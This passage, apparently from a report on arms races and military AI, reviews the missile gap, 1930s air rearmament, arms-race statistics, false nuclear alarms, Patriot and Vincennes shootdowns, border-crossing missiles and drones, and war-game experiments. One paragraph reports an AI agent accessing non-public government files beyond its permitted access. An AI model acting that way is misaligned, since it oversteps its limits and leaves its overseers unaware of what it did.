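The first Soviet long-range missile, the SS-6, was enormous, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. Soviet leaders therefore decided to deploy very few and wait for a better model. American intelligence could detect test flights but had no way to detect this decision, so analysts who knew that tests were continuing inferred that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely.

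US intelligence also had to decide whether the lack of evidence for Soviet missile sites meant that they did not exist. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, which should have been hard to hide. The air force replied that the sites existed but had not been found, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

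A failed search proves more when it covers more ground. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that photographs cover 30% of the places where a site might be. The chance of missing every site is 49% if there are two (0.7 × 0.7) and about 3% if there are ten. Finding nothing is therefore much stronger evidence against a big programme than against a small one. This calculation assumes that the sites' locations are unrelated to where the planes searched, but the air force could reply that the Soviet Union would build where the planes had not been.

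With so little evidence, the agencies disagreed in ways that suited their own interests. In August 1960 the air force forecast 700 missiles by mid-1963, the director of the CIA preferred 400, and the army and navy forecast 200. All three figures were more than twice the true number. The document containing these forecasts had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter connect to the short-term interests of the armed services.

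A Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 that May, on a flight meant to photograph two of the suspected sites. This ended the flights over Soviet territory. The first usable satellite photographs arrived in August. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and they improved quickly over the next year. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that Khrushchev was boasting of a missile force that hardly existed.

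That June, most of the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. In September they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), their revised estimate, which the State Department later published, claimed good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. Analysts could also recognise the sites because they closely resembled installations at the test ranges. The air force dissented, estimating about 50. The new estimate forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91, while the air force forecast about 250.

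The American build-up continued after the photographs had corrected the mistake. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the country was falling behind. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recounts that, once he was in office, it emerged that the United States was, if anything, ahead. His administration still settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a large fleet of missile submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave the reason in a 1967 speech described by the history website Weapons and Warfare. The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and Washington was unsure whether it would. McNamara also thought the American build-up had affected what Soviet leaders built next.

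His account fits the spiral model well, but it may overstate the role of fear of the Soviet Union. He was also under pressure from the general in charge of American bombers and missiles, who wanted 10,000 Minutemen, and from the many members of Congress who wanted a large force. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missiles had been too low for most of the 1960s. If he was right, the missile gap is a poor guide to the usual direction of error. It is famous because the error was so large and because the issue helped decide an election.

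### When the hidden build-up belonged to an aggressor

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force. Germany secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and German companies designed airliners that could double as bombers. In March 1935 the Nazi government announced that the air force existed, and Hitler told visiting British ministers that it was already as strong as Britain's. His claim was false, but like Khrushchev's later boast, it worked because foreigners could not check it.

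British leaders had at first underestimated how fast Germany would build up its air force. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who soon became prime minister, assured Parliament that Britain would keep a comfortable lead in the air. Six months later he admitted that he had been "completely wrong" about the future. The government then adopted a plan for about 1,500 front-line aircraft by 1937.

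The historian Wesley Wark found in *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985) that British intelligence, which had been playing down German strength, began to exaggerate it from about 1936, particularly the danger that bombers would devastate London at the start of a war. This fear was one reason Britain accepted Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia in 1938. The exaggeration thus encouraged concessions as well as arming, which had been Britain's response to an exaggerated estimate in 1909.

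Britain was still broadly right to fear Germany, and failing to rearm would have been disastrous. The fighters and radar stations it acquired in the late 1930s helped to defeat the German air offensive of 1940. They were also more clearly defensive than most weapons. Neither could bomb a German city, so a peaceful Germany would have had little reason to fear them.

A smaller build-up would probably have been safe in 1909 and 1960, but not in 1935. British ministers in 1935 and American officials in 1960 had similar evidence: a rival's boasts and some signs of industrial activity, with a large area that nobody could inspect. They could not tell from the evidence about weapons which kind of rival they faced.

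### Whether arms races lead to war

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace looked for a general pattern in 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with three (4%) of the other 71.

Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at the same time, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that Wallace took growth of 4% to 5% a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, annual growth is above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%.

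Paul Diehl re-examined the link between arms races and war in 1983 and found it much weaker than earlier research had. In his set of 86 great-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, three of the 12 that followed a mutual build-up ended in war (25%), compared with ten of the other 74 (14%). Most of these wars had no arms race before them.

Two changes account for much of the difference, and one is the definition of a mutual build-up. Wallace multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so a pair growing at 30% and 3% scores the same as a pair growing at 10% and 9%. Diehl required both sides to average at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute, which excludes the first pair. That pair looks like a state preparing to attack a neighbour that has barely reacted. Counting it as an arms race strengthens the link between arms races and war, but the link then provides little evidence about spirals.

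Diehl also changed what counts as one war. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so a war between three allies and two enemies counted as six cases. A single arms race that ended in a single war could then look like six independent confirmations. The two world wars supplied many of Wallace's cases. Diehl combined such pairs, which left him with half as many wars.

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) compared the rival methods on great-power disputes and concluded that build-ups did make war more likely, though by less than Wallace had found. Some disputes that seemed to contradict this were followed within a few years by war between the same rivals. She also found evidence that the link was much weaker after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave great powers a strong reason to stop short of war.

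All these studies started from disputes, so they missed any arms race that had kept rivals from quarrelling. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to correct this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005). They started from pairs of states that historians regard as rivals and looked for periods between 1816 and 1993 when both raised their military spending or troop numbers by at least 8% a year for three years running. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have a military dispute and to go to war. This counts against the idea that arms races usually deter conflict.

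| | Cases | What counts as an arms race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 great-power disputes | High product of the two growth rates | War in 82% with a race, 4% without |
| Diehl | 86 great-power disputes | Both sides average at least 8% for three years | War in 25% with a race, 14% without |
| Sample | Great-power disputes | Compares both methods | War more likely, mainly before 1945 |
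| Gibler, Rider and Hutchison | Rival pairs, whether or not in a dispute | Both sides grow by at least 8% in each of three years | Disputes and war both more likely |

None of this shows that arms races cause wars, because a bitter rivalry may cause both. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of states, suppose arming has no effect on war. Twenty pairs are bitter enemies with a 50% chance of war, and 16 of them race. Eighty are mild rivals with a 5% chance of war, and 20 of them race. The 36 racing pairs will fight nine wars on average, a rate of 25%, and the 64 others will fight five, a rate of 8%. Racing pairs go to war about three times as often, even though racing doesn't affect their chance of war. Studying only rivals reduces this problem, but some rivalries are still far worse than others. States may also arm because they expect a war.

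The figures are even less useful for separating open arming from hidden arming, because they record what states spent, not what their rivals believed. German spending figures for 1909 would show no trace of the four to eight extra dreadnoughts that frightened the British cabinet. In the 1930s the German government financed much of its rearmament with bills drawn on a dummy company, partly to conceal it, so the official budget understated the build-up when secrecy mattered most. The figures therefore cannot show whether an unverifiable build-up is more dangerous than a visible one.

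### Whether military AI is an arms race

Scharre, an American defence analyst, applied Wallace's definition to military AI in 2021 and concluded that there was no arms race. He argued that AI was a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. The United States and China might well be comparable rivals whose policies depended on each other, but spending on military AI was far too small to qualify. An outside estimate, which he admitted was crude, put American spending on military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget.

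Spending has grown since. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion, mostly for drones. That is about 1.4% of the total request of about $960 billion. The earlier figure covered AI research, while this one includes buying aircraft. If the two were comparable, they would imply growth of about 18% a year, fast enough to count as an arms race by Wallace's standard. But the extra $8.4 billion would have added only about 0.2% a year to the total defence budget.

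China publishes no figure for autonomous weapons. Its announced defence budget has lately grown by about 7% a year, which is below both Wallace's threshold and Diehl's, although outside analysts believe the budget omits much of China's military spending. American spending may soon grow much faster. In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026, and the share for autonomous weapons could rise with it. Rapid growth in one country alone is not an arms race under either definition.

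By that test, Scharre's conclusion still holds for 2026, but the test works poorly for software. An item's share of the budget shows its size but not how fast it is growing, and neither figure shows how much military power the money buys. Britain had to pay for every dreadnought it added, but updating the software on drones that a state already owns would barely change its budget. Low spending is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it was in 1909.

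Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a looser test and hold that arms race dynamics in military AI are already observable. They cite the exchange of knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the spread of AI that armies have tried out in current wars. These are good signs of competition, but they do not show that any of the states is arming because of what another has built, as a spiral requires.

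Scharre himself thought that "security dilemma" described the situation better than "arms race", and that the competition was dangerous at any level of spending. He feared the pressure to match a rival's speed, and also that militaries that believed they were in a race would skip tests. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were short of time and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Their deadline came from the programme's own funding, so the episode is good evidence that haste makes new weapons unsafe, but it does not show how much of the haste in military AI comes from fear of a rival.

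## False alarms, accidental strikes and failures of automated weapons

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks, and the officers on duty disbelieved them. Crews of automated air defences had less time to question the information they received, and they shot down an airliner and two friendly aircraft. Missiles and drones have also strayed into other countries, whose governments then had to work out whether the incursions were deliberate. None of these events started a war, but the reasons varied, and some would not apply to autonomous weapons.

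### Nuclear attacks that were not happening

The United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars, which tracked the missiles themselves. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called the use of both a fundamental feature of the system, because the sensors rely on different physical effects and can check each other. NORAD, an American-Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

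| | What the screens showed | Cause | Warning time in a real attack | Why officers disbelieved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles | Test data reached the live display | Up to about 30 minutes | The sensors had detected no launches |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then 200, and later land-based ones | A faulty chip changed zeros to twos | A few minutes for submarine missiles, about 30 for the others | The sensors were clear, and the numbers followed no pattern and differed between command posts |
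| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Probably sunlight reflected off clouds | About 15 minutes from radar, perhaps 30 with satellites | Five missiles seemed too few for a first strike |

The figure of 1,400 missiles comes from declassified papers that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, released in 2020. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers at the time reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. It got a separate test centre afterwards, for $16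 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to establish that the satellites had detected no missiles. In a well-known story, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone Carter at three in the morning when he learned that the attack was not real. The November alarm happened mid-morning in Washington, so if the story is true, it probably happened on another date.

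The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that top American leaders had not been told about it. The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that the forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting. He wrote privately that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Neither government could check the other's safeguards. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start one of their own, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

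NORAD continuously tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos. When Strategic Air Command's screen showed incoming missiles, its staff called NORAD, which had detected none. Strategic Air Command's duty officer still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions were to do so at any sign of attack.

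Poor design allowed a broken chip to produce a convincing false warning of an attack. NORAD staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other command posts. The officers did better than the system, since they compared the warnings with data that came directly from some of the sensors. But their procedures were slow to stop, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. This set off the alarm again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officials dealt with the second alarm at a lower level and that the president's emergency aircraft did not move.

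NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test message and added a screen showing what NORAD was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, in most circumstances, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct data before alerting the bombers. These changes dealt with the known faults, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

Most alarms were far more ordinary. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections in the 18 months to June 1980 that might have threatened North America, or about two a week. Only four led to a conference of senior officers. These were the November and June alarms, a piece of a rocket that fell out of orbit in October 1979, and a Soviet training launch in which one missile seemed to be heading for the United States. The falling rocket looked like a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's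 military assistant, received a call about it at four in the morning. He recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes" in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

In the Soviet case, the false alarm came from the sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked alarms from a new set of satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that one satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at the moment of the alarm. They guess that high clouds reflected sunlight and that the satellite mistook the glare for missile exhaust. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to prevent false alarms from natural background light, but that angle helped to cause this one. The equipment had not broken, but its designers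 had not allowed for this rare alignment.

Petrov reported the alarm as false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Chatham House, a British research institute, adds that he knew from experience that the warning system was unreliable. His argument about numbers was sensible, but it would not have helped in 1980, when the American display showed 200 missiles within seconds.

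Horowitz probably overstates the danger in writing that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. According to Chatham House, a confirmed warning could have led to a preliminary command preparing Soviet forces to receive a launch order. Several levels of command stood between Petrov and a launch order, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Still, tensions were high, because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and its leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an attack.

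### Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system can track many aircraft at once and, in some settings, fire by itself, but on this occasion people decided to fire. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Captain Will Rogers decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

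A navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing at a normal speed and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told Rogers that a fighter was descending towards the ship. One of them had also reported a military code, which may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, since he had left his equipment pointed there. Fogarty thought that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

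The main failure was operator error, but the design of the displays made the error easier to make. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts found another possible cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the distant aircraft instead of the airliner.

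Keeping a person in control did not help here, because the machine's information was better than the captain's. An autonomous weapon might have held its fire, or it might have attacked any aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer radio warnings. The airliner would have met that description, because its pilots could not hear most of the ship's warnings, which went out on a military frequency.

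Iran called the attack deliberate, while the United States said it was a mistake made in self-defence. Two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iran's leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. If so, this misreading made Iran more willing to make peace, because it was exhausted and could not hope to defeat the United States. A stronger country with the same suspicion might have retaliated.

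Automation contributed more to two accidents in 2003, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes and communications it needed to check. The operators had also trained mainly to recognise missiles, not to question the software.

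The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi one and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody. Neither crew knew the other was on the same side, and they came close to destroying both the aircraft and the radar.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The equipment had falsely detected a ballistic missile, possibly because several radars were interfering with each other. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without intending to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The false track was a machine error, but the order became fatal because the designers had made readiness trigger firing in automatic mode and the army had chosen to use that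 mode.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles and the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Tests would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million observations, but in a war on that scale it could still cause a few mistaken attacks.

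Neither Britain nor the United States suspected the other of an attack, because they were allies and could examine the same equipment together. If a Patriot had shot down a Russian aircraft for the same reasons, Russia would have found the true explanation much harder to believe.

### Missiles and drones that crossed borders

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. The air force later said in court papers that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in. Pakistan, whose request for a joint investigation India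 had refused, could not verify either explanation.

Pakistan had to judge India's intent mainly from the lack of other signs of an attack. One unarmed missile had come down on no obvious target, no others followed, and Indian forces were not preparing for war. The two countries had also renewed a ceasefire in Kashmir the year before. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. If that report is right, Pakistan's restraint depended on an officer or minister having time to notice that the launch was odd. Pakistan also complained that India had not used the hotline between their armed forces.

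If the same malfunction had happened in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing missiles at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan could not have told the accidental missile from the rest. An Indian claim that it was an accident would have sounded like an excuse.

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing about 90 missiles at Ukraine, a missile exploded at a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Early news reports, citing an American official, blamed Russia, as did the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. If they were right, Russia had killed people in a NATO country. Poland called an emergency meeting and put some of its forces on higher alert, but waited for evidence before accusing anyone of an attack.

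By the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought that a Ukrainian air defence missile fired to stop the Russian attack had gone astray. The debris came from an S-300, a Soviet design that both Russia and Ukraine used, so it did not show by itself who had fired the missile. The flight path was more useful, because NATO aircraft had been watching the area, and President Biden said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. Zelensky continued to dispute this, but Poland found no sign of a deliberate attack. Poland could safely wait a day because nobody expected a second missile and waiting would not have weakened its defences.

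Intent was harder to judge on the night of 9 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of them. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had sent some drones off course and that it had warned Poland. President Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake, but Polish prime minister Donald Tusk insisted it was not.

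Tusk's case rested partly on the number of drones. Twenty drones are extremely unlikely to get lost separately in one night, but jamming satellite signals can send many off course at once. Several of the drones were cheap decoys without explosives. Russia might have sent decoys to test Poland's defences, but it also used them routinely to distract Ukraine's.

Poland could respond without determining whether Russia had intended the drone flight. Shooting down drones protected Polish territory without killing any Russians. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, and the alliance moved more aircraft to its eastern border. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called the flight reckless whether or not it was intentional. The worst damage on the ground was to a house that was probably hit by a missile from a Polish fighter, although the first reports blamed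 a drone.

The owner of a piece of software may not learn for months what it has done, whereas India knew almost at once that it had launched a missile. In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) belonging to OpenAI accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. The incident was not military, and nobody had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. But if a government's software entered a rival's military network in the same way, that government might sincerely deny it for two months, and the rival would have good reason to think it was lying.

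### Whether accidents start wars

Blainey, who saw the Seven Years' War as a real contest and not an accident, argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war had been unintended. Leaders did not intend to lose, and might not have intended a war to be so long or bloody, but they had chosen to fight. They usually did so because the two sides disagreed about which was stronger and both expected to gain more by fighting than by negotiating. On this view, leaders can use a stray missile as an excuse for war, but it would not be their reason for fighting.

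The border incidents fit his argument fairly well. Pakistan and Poland did not want war, so they looked for an innocent explanation or limited their response. Poland avoided war in 2025 even though its prime minister believed the incursion was deliberate.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 is a harder case for Blainey. The crews of two American destroyers, relying mostly on radar and sonar signals, reported a North Vietnamese torpedo attack. Historians now think there was almost certainly no attack that night, although a real one had taken place two days earlier. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force three days after the report. Blainey's defenders can reply that Johnson's government was already considering a wider war, so the false report was only the occasion for escalating. That is plausible, but false alarms are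 most dangerous in this situation, when a government is close to fighting and needs only a little more evidence.

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classified only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Even in these three, fear of an imminent attack was not the only motive. Reiter thought that pre-emption was rare partly because striking first harms a state politically. For example, Israel's leaders had warning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack in October 1973 but decided not to strike first, largely because they feared losing American support.

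His count is good evidence against the idea that states often attack because they think they are about to be attacked. It is weaker evidence about how much harm such attacks do, because it gives the First World War the same weight as a short border war. It also covers a period when most armies needed days or weeks to prepare an offensive, so a frightened government often had time to learn more. And autonomous weapons might lead to war in ways that would not count as pre-emption, for example if a machine fired by mistake and the other side retaliated.

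Hart and Goldwater were equally confident about nuclear alarms. They wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had judged the data at every step and no machine could order an attack. They also defended the decision to start the bombers' engines, which saved time and was easy to reverse. The defence commentator Peter Huessy draws on their findings in an opinion piece, *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, to argue that critics of American land-based missiles have exaggerated the danger. GAO was more worried and thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. These judgements are compatible, since the alarms could have badly damaged relations with the Soviet Union without leading anyone to launch a missile.

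The Arms Control Association instead credits luck, but the record is too short to show how much luck was involved. If the Cold War produced 20 serious nuclear alarms and each had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war would have been 12%. If each had a 1% chance, it would have been 82%. The peaceful outcome makes the lower figure more likely but does not rule out the higher one.

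The record is also selective. If one of these alarms had led to nuclear war, probably nobody would be writing about them, so the record may understate the danger. But the well-known alarms are the frightening ones, and before June 1980 NORAD did not keep records of false messages caused by its own equipment. A list of famous cases may therefore make the typical alarm look more dangerous than it was.

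Most of the alarms also came when nobody expected an immediate attack. Suppose that radars and satellites are 100 times more likely to show no attack when there is none than when there is one. An officer who first puts the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 will lower it to about one in 100,000 after seeing that they show none. In a severe crisis, an officer who starts at 50% will still put it at about 1% after the same readings. Sagan similarly warned that a false alarm during high tension, or at the same time as a real Soviet missile test, might have ended differently.

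The most important difference between the nuclear alarms and the mistaken shootings may have been how much time people had to doubt the machines. NORAD's officers had several minutes and a second source of data, while the Patriot crew that killed the British airmen had about a minute and could not reach anyone with better information. Differences in authority may also have mattered. A duty officer at Strategic Air Command could order bombers to start their engines but could not launch a nuclear attack, whereas a ship's captain or a Patriot crew could fire without further approval. An autonomous weapon can do the same, and may fire before anyone has time to object. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, assured Carter in 1980 that "human safeguards" would keep a false alarm from causing anything irreversible. Those safeguards were people who could question a warning before weapons were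 fired, and militaries that adopted autonomous weapons would be removing them.

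## War games, survey experiments and simulations

Experimenters can run the same crisis twice and change only one fact, which is impossible with historical cases. Researchers have used this method to study how people judge a rival's weapons, how officers react when a rival shoots down a drone, and how readily people defer to a machine. They have also used language models and equations to simulate governments. The main drawback is that experiments and simulations are less realistic than real crises, since participants don't face the consequences of a war.

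### Whether people see their own arming as a rival does

Jervis observed that leaders tend to assume a rival knows they mean no harm. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether the Chinese and American publics share this tendency. Their survey experiment randomly assigned each respondent one version of a question, so the different versions probably explain any large difference in the answers. The answers were consistent with the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents.

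Considering the other side's point of view often made respondents favour escalation over cooperation, even though scholars have often recommended empathy as a remedy. The effect seems to depend on what people already believe about the rival. An American who imagines that Chinese leaders are frightened may favour reassurance, while one who imagines that they see an opportunity may want more weapons. Abbe (2026), in a review of behavioural research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that taking a rival's perspective can make conflict worse.

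Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the security dilemma works in both directions. Each of these should make people feel less threatened, but none easily did. This suggests that explaining a spiral may not be enough to end it. The result is weaker evidence against Jervis's claim that distinguishable weapons make states safer, because respondents were prompted to think about defensive weapons but did not see a rival buy only those.

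When people played out a formal model of reassurance in a laboratory, some managed to reassure each other. But players overall cooperated clearly less often than the model predicted, and success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

These results may not apply to leaders, because governments do not poll the public before they mobilise. Kertzer examined 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded in 2022 that scholars overstate the difference between the groups. Leaders still have advisers and secret intelligence, which a survey does not provide.

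A cabinet may not catch mistakes that a single minister would miss. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. One was intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that people meant to do whatever they did. If cabinets share it, they may be no quicker than one person to accept that a stray missile was a malfunction. In a later experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and new information changed their minds less. The experiment tested beliefs about resolve rather than hostility, so groups might respond differently to an inspector's report, but it is still a reason to doubt that good evidence would quickly calm a suspicious government.

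### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team played an American planning staff with 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone, and in the other three it was a plane whose crew of four died. Players were randomly assigned to one of the two versions, which were otherwise identical.

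None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crewed aircraft did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and the same three teams would have recommended strikes either way, the chance that all three would have drawn the crewed version is 1 in 35, or about 3%. The difference is probably real, but seven games are too few to estimate its size.

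Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. They also feared that an air strike would kill Katunians and provoke a response. Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily and accepted more risk. Two of their three teams would have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even these teams tried to limit the violence, and one chose to strike a single missile site from outside Katunian airspace.

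Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Anger about deaths is therefore not the only cause of the difference. In 2015, Russia similarly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone but retaliated when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later.

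The war game had limits. The players were American, faced a scripted opponent and knew that no real crew had died. The countries were also fictional, but this may matter less than it seems. In a set of survey experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found no evidence that making a situation hypothetical substantially changed people's responses. The identity of the countries did matter in some situations. Adding detail also weakened the effects the researchers were measuring, and a real crisis has far more detail than any survey.

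A milder response to losing drones might also encourage rivals to shoot at them, and Lin-Greenberg found support for this in another war game. As a hypothetical example, if a state in a crisis shoots down a rival's crewed aircraft 2% of the time and the rival strikes back 80% of the time, strikes follow in 1.6% of crises. If the state shoots down drones 20% of the time and the rival strikes back after only 10% of those attacks, strikes follow in 2% of crises. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones would then make strikes slightly more common, even though each loss was much less likely to lead to one. Lin-Greenberg adds that a state might retaliate more strongly if repeated losses damaged its ability to operate, which would happen sooner to a state with few drones.

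His players also lost a remotely piloted drone that had harmed nobody. Losing an autonomous drone would probably provoke no more anger. But if an autonomous drone killed the crew of a fishing boat, the boat's government would have deaths to respond to, like the three teams that recommended strikes.

### Machine speed and human haste

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) is an exploratory study that included a war game with autonomous weapons. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used that choice to show resolve. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

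This is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's findings, because his teams had half an hour to discuss how to respond to a loss, and some players who suggested a strike were dissuaded by others. Software that fired back immediately would remove that discussion. Both governments might still treat the losses as minor if the return fire hit only drones, but if it hit a missile site and killed the people working there, the lower stakes of the original loss would no longer help prevent escalation.

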